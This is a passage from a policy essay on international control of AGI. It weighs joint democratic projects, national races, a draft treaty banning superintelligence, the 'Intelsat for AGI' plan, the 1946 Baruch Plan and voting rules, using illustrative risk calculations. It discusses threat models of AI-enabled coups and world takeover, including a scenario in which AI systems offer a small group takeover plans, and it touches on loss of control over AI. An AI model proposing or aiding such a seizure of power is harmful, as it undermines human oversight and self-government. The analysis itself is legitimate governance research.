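This multiplication is valid only if the leaders' impulses are independent, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, in *Democracy Report 2026*. The list includes the United States and Britain, both likely members of a coalition. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years, although its elections have held up so far. Ebenezer Dukakis, replying to MacAskill and Hadshar on the forum, expects a global project to make such failures even more correlated. People often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home, so they might treat every national election as a contest for control of the project.

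Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that one decade in ten is bad for democracy everywhere, and that in a bad decade each leader has a 65% chance of authoritarian impulses, against 15% in a normal one. The average is still 20%. But the chance that all four leaders have them at once is now

0.1 × 0.65⁴ + 0.9 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 1.8%,

about eleven times the original estimate. That is still far below 20%, so the inference that several governments are safer than one survives, although the benefit is much smaller than the simple model suggests. It also assumes that each government has enough control to stop the others, which is a matter of votes, keys and soldiers as well as membership.

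### Why only democracies

MacAskill and Hadshar argue for including several governments, but far from all of them. Their least controversial reason for this limit is feasibility. The United States would have to give up a great deal of power to a global democratic body, and if reformers insisted on one, the country might refuse any partnership and build AGI alone.

They also argue that a wider membership would add little moral diversity. They want many moral views represented because this makes it more likely that at least some of those in charge are thoughtful, and because people with different views can compromise. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten), while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. They add that neither arrangement would represent most of the beings whose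 interests matter, because most of these are future people, animals or digital minds.

This argument has some merit if the aim is to sample moral opinions, since a sample of a few thousand people already contains most of the views that a much larger one would. But governments, not the people they represent, would run the project. Going from one government to eight is a gain of 0.9 orders of magnitude, while going from eight to the UN's 193 members is a gain of 1.4. The choice of members is also far from random. The eight countries that MacAskill and Hadshar consider most likely to take part are the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, none of which is in Africa, Latin America or South Asia.

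The bigger problem is that people want representation to protect themselves, as well as to make the views represented more diverse. Someone in Nigeria may doubt that her moral views are unusual and still want a government that can object if the project harms her. MacAskill and Hadshar propose that outsiders receive major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It is hard to see what would make those assurances credible once the project is strong enough to disarm everybody.

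Their most controversial reason is that including everyone might increase the risk of authoritarianism. They cite a survey in which, by their figures, 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by the army or by a strong leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts. In the eight likely members, 31% did.

Pew surveyed 30,861 people in early 2023. However, Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) reports a median of 31% across all 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. The 64% looks like an average weighted by population. If so, India, which has roughly two-fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, accounts for about 35 of the 64 points, and the average for the other 23 countries would be about 49%.

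Weighting by population is reasonable for a world body in which everyone has an equal vote. But MacAskill and Hadshar want votes in their coalition fixed by country, and a global body could do the same. India would then have only the share of votes that the founders gave it, so the survey's gap between 64% and 31% is weaker evidence against a wide membership than it appears.

Approving of a strong leader also does not mean wanting to abolish elections. Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues (2024), in *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal*, found that solid majorities in all 24 countries also called representative democracy a good system. When interviewers asked what would improve democracy, hardly anyone suggested replacing it. The coalition's leading member, the United States, is not especially resistant to authoritarian ideas. VOA reports that American support for a strong leader (26%)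 and for military rule (15%) was higher than in half of the other countries. Sweden, where support was lowest, is not among the eight. Membership depends on alliances and chip factories and has little to do with public attachment to democracy.

The case for excluding authoritarian governments is stronger when it concerns the governments themselves. A dictator with a seat on the board already has the ambitions that count as a 20% risk in the simple model. But China is the strongest potential rival, and excluding it leaves it with a reason to race, steal the model weights or bomb the data centres. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that the prospect of a world government would make such actions more likely.

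### What a national race does to the country that runs it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build AGI would endanger the democracy it was meant to protect. The paper replies to supporters of a national project, who often say that the United States must win in order to protect liberal democracy from China. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

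They accept, for the sake of argument, the racers' belief that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. But a weapon that could overwhelm the Chinese army could also overwhelm opponents at home. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over Congress, the courts and the rest of the country that the United States had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this worse because the builders have to work quickly and in secret, so legislators and the public have little chance to impose conditions.

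Soldiers can refuse an illegal order. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligent system would likewise need principles that override its operators' instructions, and they doubt that anyone could work these out during a race. The institutions that would have to insist on such principles are also getting weaker. By Nord and colleagues' measure, legislative constraints on the American executive fell by a third in 2025, to their lowest level in more than a century.

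This is the trap of the title, and it is hard for a supporter of racing to answer. A country has much less reason to race if superintelligence would not be decisive, but if it would be, the country has to worry about its own project leaders as well as Beijing. The supporter's best reply is that an American coup is less likely than Chinese domination after a Chinese victory. That may be true, but the comparison requires an estimate of both dangers, and supporters of a national project usually estimate only one.

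Katzke and Futerman describe two further dangers, war and loss of control over the AI. The project loses its lead if rivals can steal its work. If they can't, they may attack before the project finishes. An advantage that appears too suddenly for rivals to respond also leaves the developers little time to learn how to control the AI.

These dangers change the incentives. Katzke and Futerman model the decision as a trust dilemma, the kind of deadlock that inspectors can break. Say that both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is better when

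10p > 2p + 1 × (1 − p),

that is, when p is greater than one in nine. Verification could then be quite poor and still be good enough. But this depends heavily on the value of winning alone. If a government values that at 9 instead of 2, it needs to be more than 50% confident, and if it values it above 10, it will race even against a rival that is certain to stop. President Trump's remark that whoever masters AI first wins suggests a figure at the high end. The point about coups matters here, because a president who believed it should value winning less.

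*The Manhattan Trap* supports only part of MacAskill and Hadshar's position. Katzke and Futerman, who wrote it, also oppose a national project that answers to one government, but they want states to agree not to build superintelligence. A coalition of democracies that tried to build it before China would still be racing. Whoever seized the joint project could also overpower every member state, so the danger to constitutions would remain.

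### Would anyone win the race?

All of this assumes that somebody gets far ahead, but progress may be too slow or too widely shared for that. Katzke and Futerman think a gradual lead would seldom become decisive, because states that fell behind would see the danger coming and could steal the research or intervene, and useful techniques would spread across borders before anyone pulled away. MacAskill and Hadshar also list slow progress, with competitors soon catching up, as a possible outcome.

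If progress does turn out this way, a joint project that banned all others would be worse than unnecessary. It would create a monopoly where none would have existed. So the case for it depends on q, the probability that unrestrained rivalry produces a single winner. Take the earlier illustrative figures, a 20% chance of autocracy if one democratic leader wins and 1.8% if four leaders share control, and assume that the joint project certainly dominates. The joint project is then safer when

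q × 20% > 1.8%,

or when q is more than about 9%. Someone who thinks a single winner quite unlikely could still favour joint control on these numbers. Someone who thinks joint control would be mostly for show would need a much higher q.

But even a small lead might be enough to concentrate power. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, argues that the winner of the present race will have only a short lead, though a tiny group could still control the world's only superintelligences for some months. During those months, the AI systems could offer the group plans, some of which would amount to taking over the world. A rival six months behind would then be too late to stop the group.

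### Would a coalition really share control?

A coalition's strongest member might also control it. MacAskill's own plan, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most matters alone. For those decisions, the n in the formula is one, and the chance of autocracy returns to 20%. MacAskill answers that the most important decisions, such as what the AI should obey, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. He also thinks the realistic alternative is American control without any partners, so even modest constraints would be an improvement.

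That is a fair answer as long as the partners can enforce their rights. They have leverage before AGI exists, because the United States needs Dutch machines and Japanese materials to make advanced chips. Once the project has superintelligence, it may be able to replace those suppliers, and the partners would then lose most of their leverage. An American president who wanted to seize the project would do better to wait until then. The partners therefore need to secure controls at the start that will still work without that leverage.

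### Would private competition disperse power better?

Some people would rather avoid a single project altogether. *Two AI Futures to Choose From* (Naam 2026) favors a world in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI. Naam expects accidents and misuse, as with the printing press and the internet, but argues that plural societies have been more resilient and have done more for people's freedom. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is an exception. One of MacAskill's main hesitations about an international project, according to the companion note from Forethought, is that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would.

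The historical record is good evidence for ordinary technologies, but MacAskill and Hadshar fear that the owner of a superintelligence could use it to stop everyone else from building one, which no owner of an early printing press could do. Competition disperses power only while the competitors stay roughly level. If one company pulls ahead, its AI will by default obey its chief executive or its board, and corporate boards were not designed to restrain a ruler. MacAskill and Hadshar also expect that the government would step in anyway, hastily and without foreign partners.

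A forum user called damc4 objected that officials would be just as tempted to seize power as executives. Elected governments work fairly well in normal conditions, but nobody has tried them where a few office-holders could seize so much power so quickly. This is a strong objection to a national project but a weaker one to a joint project, because officials from several countries would have to collude. It still has some force if most of those officials answer to Washington.

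The United States, where "well-regulated" competition matters most, does not yet have it either. On 29 September 2026 the heads of the largest American AI companies signed what they called a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, notes that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Neither the joint project nor the regulator has been built, and a sceptic who compares the worst imaginable project with the best imaginable regulator will favour the regulator.

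*AI 2040* proposes something in between. The United States and China make a verified deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies in several countries catch up with the leaders and proceed slowly. Each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal breaks down. This would preserve rivals without letting them race, but it requires the two governments to agree on far more than they have so far.

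### Risks that add up over time

Whichever arrangement governments choose, they will have to live with its risks for more than one year. If the chance of disaster is h in each year, the chance of at least one disaster in T years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵀ.

Suppose the chance that somebody gains unchecked power over the rest of the world is 3% a year under rivalry, and the chance that somebody captures an international authority is 1% a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

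| Arrangement | Chance per year | Years | Total chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rivalry | 3% | 20 | 46% |
| Authority | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| Authority | 1% | 100 | 63% |
| Rivalry | 3% | 100 | 95% |

The authority is safer than rivalry over any given period. But if rivalry would be dangerous for only twenty years, perhaps because defences against AI then catch up, an authority that lasts a century does more harm than it prevents. With these numbers, the two risks are equal if the authority lasts about 61 years. The risk that nobody could close the authority once rivalry stopped being dangerous is one reason to make the first arrangement explicitly temporary, as MacAskill and Hadshar recommend.

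The table also assumes that the authority ends the rivalry. If China stayed outside and kept racing, the authority might reduce the yearly risk from rivalry only from 3% to 2%. Adding the authority's 1% risk of capture would bring the total back to almost exactly 3%.

The yearly chance of capture could also change over time. If the authority's members learned from early abuses and the yearly chance halved every twenty years, the total chance of capture would never exceed about 33%, however long the authority lasted. If the yearly chance doubled every twenty years, capture within a century would be almost certain. AI could lower the chance by helping auditors expose abuses, or raise it by helping an official hide them. National governments give little reason to expect the chance to stay constant, since the number of countries sliding towards autocracy has nearly quadrupled in twenty years.

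## How much power the authority is given

The risk from an international authority depends on how likely it is to be captured and how much harm a captor could do. That harm depends mostly on the powers that the founders grant. The founders can choose from four main mandates.

| Mandate | What the authority may do | What a captor would gain | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Visit sites, take measurements and report | Members' secrets and the ability to falsify findings | Violators can ignore the report |
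| License | Grant, refuse and withdraw permission | The ability to favour friends and hold back rivals | States that never joined can go ahead anyway |
| Prohibit | Define forbidden work, search for it and call for punishment | A legal pretext for coercing others | Somebody may do the work in secret |
| Own and build | Run the dangerous plants, or train the AI, itself | The technology | The leading state has to hand over its lead |

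A licensing body controls only those who accept that they need its permission or who depend on its members for equipment. For example, a company that wants to mine the floor of the high seas needs a contract from the International Seabed Authority. But the United States never joined the Authority, and in April 2025 President Trump told US officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

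An advantage of a ban is that, if nobody builds superintelligence, anyone who seized control of the authority would gain only its powers to search and punish. They could still build superintelligence if they were able to exempt their own project from the ban.

Ownership gives anyone who captures an authority far more power, but only if the authority also physically controls what it owns. The European Atomic Energy Community has legally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil nuclear plants since the 1950s, but the plants' operators have an unlimited right to use the material. Anyone who captured the Community would therefore gain little from its legal title.

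### Only as much power as the task needs

Designers of secure computer systems give each program only the access it needs, so an attacker who takes over one program can't do much with it. By the same principle, the founders of an international authority should grant it a power only if the danger would remain without that power.

Some invented numbers show how this might work. Suppose that letting an authority switch off AI chips remotely would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 4%. Suppose also that the chance of capture is 2%, and that a captor with the switch would do a quarter as much harm as the catastrophe, while a captor without it would do almost none. The switch then removes one percentage point of risk and adds

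2% × ¼ = 0.5 points,

so the authority should have it. But a more powerful authority is also a more tempting target. If the switch raised the chance of capture from 2% to 6%, it would add 1.5 points and do more harm than good.

The main objection to a weak authority is that it leaves the danger in place. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, while the United States gave up its own. A weak treaty may even be worse than none if it persuades honest members that they are safe.

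States can still use a power that is withheld from the authority. The IAEA has no bombers, but Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear plants. So giving the authority only the powers it needs to prevent a catastrophe does not always mean keeping it small. If only a monopoly could prevent the catastrophe, the authority would need a monopoly. In 1946 the American government's advisers decided that atomic energy was such a case.

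### The plan to own atomic energy

The advisers set out their plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the State Department released in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior official in the department, chaired the responsible committee, and David Lilienthal led the technical experts. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that designed the bomb, did the most to shape the report.

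The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 argued that inspection alone could not work while nations remained rivals. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors would have to discover the owner's intentions. But if only an international Atomic Development Authority could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal, and inspectors would only have to find it. The report's experts thought nobody could hide the whole chain of work from mine to bomb.

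The authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made material suitable for bombs. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a new material turned out to be dangerous. Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as research reactors and eventually some power stations, but they would need permits and would lease their fuel from the authority. The fuel would be "denatured", or altered to make it hard to use in a bomb.

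The plan's designers wanted to keep the authority's monopoly small. They warned against giving it "any more activities than are essential for purposes of security". For example, the authority could have made all the world's radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, but they wanted nations to make many of these themselves because small national reactors could do so safely.

Anyone who captured the authority would still have gained most of the world's nuclear material and the best knowledge of how to build bombs. To limit this gain, the experts proposed that the authority have no stock of bombs and keep its dangerous material scarce and spread among countries. They estimated that anyone who seized a plant would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

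President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946 in a speech known as *The Baruch Plan*. Mining companies had lobbied him against letting the authority own mines, according to Wu's study for Congress, also titled *The Baruch Plan* (1972). He therefore asked only that the authority have "dominion" over uranium, with the details to depend on the deposit.

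Baruch also added penalties, which governments would agree on in advance, for making a bomb, seizing a plant, obstructing the authority's staff or running a dangerous project without a permit. A Security Council veto could have blocked these penalties, so he insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was that a government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret, and the Council could not spend those months arguing.

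Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed sanctions because they thought them unworkable. They saw the authority as an alarm that would give other countries time to respond, by war if necessary. Baruch replied that it might give only three months' warning. Wu points out that the United States had supported the veto when the UN Charter was drafted because it did not want others to order American troops into action, but a year later it was asking the Soviet Union to give up the same protection on the most important military question.

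The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American atomic monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on documents from Stalin's archive. He had some grounds, because the Soviet Union would have to open its territory first and trust the United States to give up its bombs later. The authority would start by surveying the world's uranium and bringing it under control. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the whole system was working, with punishments in place. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had accepted that the American lead would disappear, but over a period of years.

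The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted. When the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's proposals in December 1946, ten of its twelve members supported them, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The United States would also have lost its veto under the proposals, but it had little to fear from such a majority. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and predicted that the authority would interfere in countries' internal affairs. He would accept periodic inspection of declared plants but no permanent inspectors.

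The plan never got past the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, and the talks ended in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet nuclear test. A better-drafted plan would probably not have saved the talks. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb. The Americans were also reluctant to give up theirs. OSTI's *international control* explains that they feared Soviet troops in Europe while their own army was going home, and that they refused to surrender the bomb without adequate controls.

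The failure is therefore weak evidence about how an owner of this kind would have behaved. It is better evidence about timing, since one country already had the bomb and another was building it, so both had something to lose by agreeing. An AI authority would be easier to agree on before anyone had superintelligence, although governments also find the danger easiest to dismiss then.

### A ban on superintelligence

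In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a complete draft treaty that would prohibit developing superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the relevant problems. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe in time.

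The rules for training depend on how much computation is used, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The costs below are rough estimates that assume Nvidia H100 chips rented at $2 an hour and run at half their rated speed.

| Size of training run | Rule | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Under $11,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prior approval and monitoring | $11,000 to $1.1 million |
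| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Over $1.1 million |

These limits are strict. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times the maximum computing allowed. People could keep using existing models but could not give them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training. Scher and colleagues would rather limit an AI system's abilities than the computing used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

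A limit on computing alone would not last, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. According to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years the factor would be

3⁵ = 243,

and a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a system that would have needed about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. The treaty would therefore restrict research too. Governments would have to stop or supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and faster AI chips. The ban would extend to teaching and publishing the prohibited kinds. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

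Scher and colleagues admit that they dislike restricting research. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do the relevant work, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. That may be feasible, but the restrictions would give the authority power over what some scientists may say to their students, a power no nuclear inspectorate has.

A Coalition Technical Body would run the system from day to day. Within 120 days, members would have to move all but their smallest groups of AI chips into declared facilities, and every transfer of chips would then need the technical body's approval. The body would also keep a list of permitted training techniques. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The Council would appoint the Director-General and set policy, and could block the technical body's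 decisions. The chips might include a mechanism that let the Council switch them off if it could not verify how their owners were using them.

The technical body would have no army. Instead, the treaty would authorise member states to take "Protective Actions" against anyone, inside or outside the treaty, if credible evidence showed they were building superintelligence or about to start. A member could sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. Its action would have to be necessary and proportionate. It would have to try measures such as sanctions first, unless time was short, and publish its reasons. It could not use the action to annex territory or change a regime, and other members would promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

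This design gives more power than it seems to. Its definitions count any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. Evidence of a training run costing a little over a million dollars could therefore help to justify an air strike. The proportionality requirement ought to prevent this, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether the strike was proportionate. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could also block a Council decision against it.

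The technical body could also exempt projects above the prohibited size if its Director-General considered them safe. Someone who controlled the Director-General and could avoid a veto would be able to license the only large AI project in the world. This would require both powers to collude, or one to deceive the other, so it is much less likely than the capture of an ordinary agency, but whoever succeeded would gain much more.

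Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could use worldwide monitoring of chips and researchers for authoritarian ends. They answer that without a treaty, one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. A reader who doubts either would be accepting the monitoring to prevent something that might not happen.

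The draft's sponsors conceded in 2025 that governments did not yet have the political will for it. Calls for a ban have continued since, including Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026).

### Building AGI together

William MacAskill's plan, which Forethought published in January 2026, would have governments build AGI instead of banning it. He calls it "Intelsat for AGI", after the international consortium that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to the chip industry. Other countries and very large companies could buy shares. China could join by buying shares too, but MacAskill assumes the United States would not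 accept it as a founder.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would forbid anyone else from training a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the project's approval. To get approval, a developer would have to accept checks that the model was not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research.

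This limit is a thousand times higher than the one in the proposed ban. By the same rough calculation, a run of that size would cost about $1.1 billion. Universities and most companies could carry on much as before, because the monopoly would cover only the frontier. Intelsat for AGI would therefore restrict fewer people than the ban, but it is far more dangerous in what it would give anyone who seized control of it, because the project is supposed to end up with superintelligence.

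MacAskill wants a monopoly because a developer with no close rival can slow down without being overtaken. He thinks that even pauses of a few months could be extremely valuable while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors. The larger training runs would bring AGI sooner, but he says he would gladly accept that in return for more control over the last stages. This trade is worthwhile only if the lead is real, because if China kept up, the project would have spent its extra money on speeding up the race.

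Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they had verifiably not trained models above the limit without permission and had not attacked members. They could buy access to some of the project's AI and trade in products made with it. They would also receive a share of the profits, a fair share of newly valuable resources, and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

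The plan reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing. The founding members have less than a tenth of the world's population, so if nobody else bought in, more than 90% of humanity would divide that 10%. This might still be a good offer, because a tenth of an enormous fortune could exceed what most countries now earn, and they might get nothing from a purely American project. But as AI came to do more of the world's work, losing good standing would become more like a complete embargo. The power to decide which countries were in good standing would be valuable to anyone who captured the authority, even if they never used the AI as a weapon.

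The Soviet complaint of 1946 applies more strongly to MacAskill's proposal than to Baruch's. MacAskill offers Beijing a minority share in a project with an explicit American majority, whereas Baruch offered Moscow an authority under the United Nations that would, on paper, eventually end America's lead.

### Powers denied in advance

Founders can also write down what the authority may never do. The Pandemic Agreement that the World Health Organization's members adopted in May 2025 gives the WHO's Secretariat, including the Director-General, no authority to direct or change a country's laws or policies. It also rules out the Secretariat requiring governments to take specific measures such as turning away travellers, making vaccination compulsory or imposing lockdowns. During the negotiations, opponents in several countries had claimed that the agreement would let the WHO order lockdowns.

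The clause denying the WHO the power to give orders took away nothing that it had. The WHO's advice during the Covid-19 pandemic was not binding, and in early 2020 many governments restricted travel against that advice. The clause is useful because it settles the question before the next emergency, when a Director-General might claim that the duty to protect health implied such a power. A similar clause for an AI inspectorate could bar it from training models, keeping copies of its members' models or giving instructions to their police.

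In 1947, when the UN's Atomic Energy Commission still hoped for Soviet support, it proposed that an international agency hold nuclear material as a trustee for all the members, as Wu recounts. The treaty would set the rules for distributing plants and stockpiles, because the Commission thought the decision too important to leave to the agency. These limits did not win over the Soviet Union, which objected to the agency owning anything.

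Such clauses work best against officials who need governments to carry out their instructions. An authority with its own superintelligence might ignore the clauses. MacAskill's draft treaty would therefore build one of its prohibitions into the AI itself, which should not be loyal to any single country or person. This would be a stronger safeguard than a written clause if developers could reliably make an AI system follow it, but they cannot yet do so.

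### How mandates grow

An authority may also enlarge its own powers. The UN Security Council can act against a "threat to the peace", and it decides what counts as one. In 1945 the phrase mainly suggested armies crossing borders. In 2001 the Council ordered every country to make the financing of terrorism a crime, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to peace. Many governments welcomed both decisions. Mandates often grow through steps like these, which seem reasonable but set a precedent for less reasonable ones.

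Both AI plans contain terms whose scope could expand in the same way. Scher and colleagues define "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence, and let the technical body elaborate the list of such activities. Members of Intelsat for AGI would promise to abide by its "other agreements", with no limit on what those agreements could cover.

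Adjustable thresholds are harder to avoid, because a fixed number would soon be out of date. MacAskill lets the project itself change the 10²⁷ FLOP limit, which means it would decide how much competition it faces. These changes are not on his list of major decisions, which need broad agreement among the members, so the United States could apparently make them with its own votes. Lowering the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP would bring training runs costing about $11 million under the project's control.

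The 1946 *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that new discoveries would shift the line between safe and dangerous work. Under its plan, only the international authority would be allowed to study atomic explosives, so only the authority would know where the line belonged. The report left open which changes to the line would need the consent of individual nations, which a UN body could approve and which the authority's own staff could make.

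One remedy would be to put a formula in the treaty, such as a limit that falls by a factor of three each year, so that the staff would apply a rule instead of choosing a number. But progress is uneven. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer design behind today's language models alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. A formula would not have accounted for that drop, so somebody needs the discretion to lower the limit faster.

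Under the draft ban, if waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General could immediately change the training limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, or the boundaries of forbidden research. His change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. This is a sensible limit on emergency power, although the article does not stop him from reissuing the same change once it lapses. The Council could veto the change or dismiss him.

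The treaty protects the United States and China from the Director-General but leaves the other members with no protection against those two countries. The two could amend any part of the treaty by agreeing with each other, and the change would bind every member. The other members could only make recommendations, and a country that left would have to give up its large AI chip clusters. The two governments could therefore expand the authority's mandate when they found it convenient, even if no official sought more power.

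*International AI Institutions*, a review of 49 proposals for new bodies, lists how to update an authority's mandate among the questions that designers have yet to settle. The IAEA's experience suggests why this is difficult. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared sites. In 1997 the agency's Board approved much wider inspection powers, but they apply only to states that separately accept them. This rule prevents the agency from expanding its powers over a country without that country's consent, but it also allowed Iran to sign up to the wider inspections in 2003, never ratify them, and stop allowing them in 2021.

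## Who decides: seats, weighted votes and vetoes

An authority's members decide when to use its powers, usually by voting. A few members can turn the authority against the rest if they have enough votes to pass anything, or protect a violator if they have enough to block anything. Posner and Sykes, in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* (2014), describe a trade-off in which requiring more agreement makes it harder to exploit the outvoted but slows decisions. They survey the main voting systems and find all of them unsatisfactory.

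The harm from a deadlock depends on what happens if no vote passes. A two-thirds rule is cautious when a project needs a vote to release a dangerous AI model, because the model stays locked up if members deadlock. The same rule is risky when an authority needs a vote to shut down a secret laboratory, since a deadlock lets the laboratory keep running.

| Rule | Example | Who can act alone | Who can block | What deadlock costs |
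| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One state, one vote | UN General Assembly | Nobody | Half of the states voting, or just over a third on important questions | Usually little, since most resolutions only recommend |
| Votes by population | No major authority | Nobody | India and China together, if two-thirds must agree | The two could protect each other's laboratories |
| Votes by money | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Nobody | The United States, on the biggest decisions | Voting shares stay out of date |
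| Reserved seats | IAEA Board | Nobody | Half of the governors voting | A violation goes unreported |
| Double majority | Council of the European Union | Nobody | 13 of 27 states, or at least four with over 35% of the people | Old laws stay in force |
| Veto | UN Security Council | Nobody | Any one of five states | A violator escapes sanctions |

If every state has one vote, people in small states have far more voting power than people in large ones. The 97 smallest UN members form a majority but have less than 4% of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar object that about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as many votes per person as the United States. The number is nearer sixty among UN members, but the objection still holds. Weighting votes by population has the opposite problem, because the seven largest countries have just over half of the world's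 people and could outvote all the others.

Weighted votes are usually based on money. At the IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, votes depend mostly on the size of a member's economy. Changing the IMF's founding agreement or its members' shares takes 85% of the votes. The United States, with about 16.5%, is the only country that can block such a change alone. Developing countries have complained for decades that this weighting gives borrowers too little say.

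A double majority counts the same vote in two ways. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of the member states, and those states must contain 65% of the EU's people, so neither large nor small countries can ignore the other group. The International Seabed Authority goes further and requires support from four separate blocs of states. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) says the Authority failed to bring in the United States because it did not offer weighted votes, but the survey is rough and draws partly on conversations with language models.

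### Measuring voting power

Voting power is a member's ability to change an outcome, and it can differ greatly from the member's share of the votes. Suppose member A has 49 votes, B has 48 and C has 3, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two members can pass it and none can pass it alone, so C has as much voting power as A.

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a way to measure voting power. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

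| Winning coalition | Critical members if 51 votes win | Critical members if 67 votes win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | A, C | (loses) |
| B and C | B, C | (loses) |
| A, B and C | None | A, B |
| Banzhaf index | A ⅓, B ⅓, C ⅓ | A ½, B ½, C 0 |

Raising the threshold from 51 to 67 takes away all of C's power without changing how many votes anyone has. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, which is its main weakness. If A and B always voted together, C would have no power at the lower threshold either.

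Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist, had devised essentially the same measure in 1946, and he used it to work out how many votes countries of different sizes should have. Imagine that the people of each country vote on a question, and that their delegate then casts all the country's votes for the side that won. One citizen changes the national result only if the others split evenly. If N other citizens vote at random, the chance of an even split is about

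√(2 / πN),

which is 8% for 100 voters and 0.8% for 10,000. A citizen of a country with a hundred times as many people therefore has a tenth of the influence over its delegate. To make up for this, the country should have ten times as many votes, not a hundred times as many. Penrose's rule is that votes should be proportional to the square root of population. India has about 280 times as many people as New Zealand, so it would get about 17 times as many votes.

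The rule assumes that people make up their minds independently. Voters follow parties, newspapers and national moods, and if most people in a country think alike, there is much less reason to shrink a large country's share. The rule also assumes that a delegate follows the public's wishes, which a dictator's delegate would not.

### The IAEA's seats for the most advanced states

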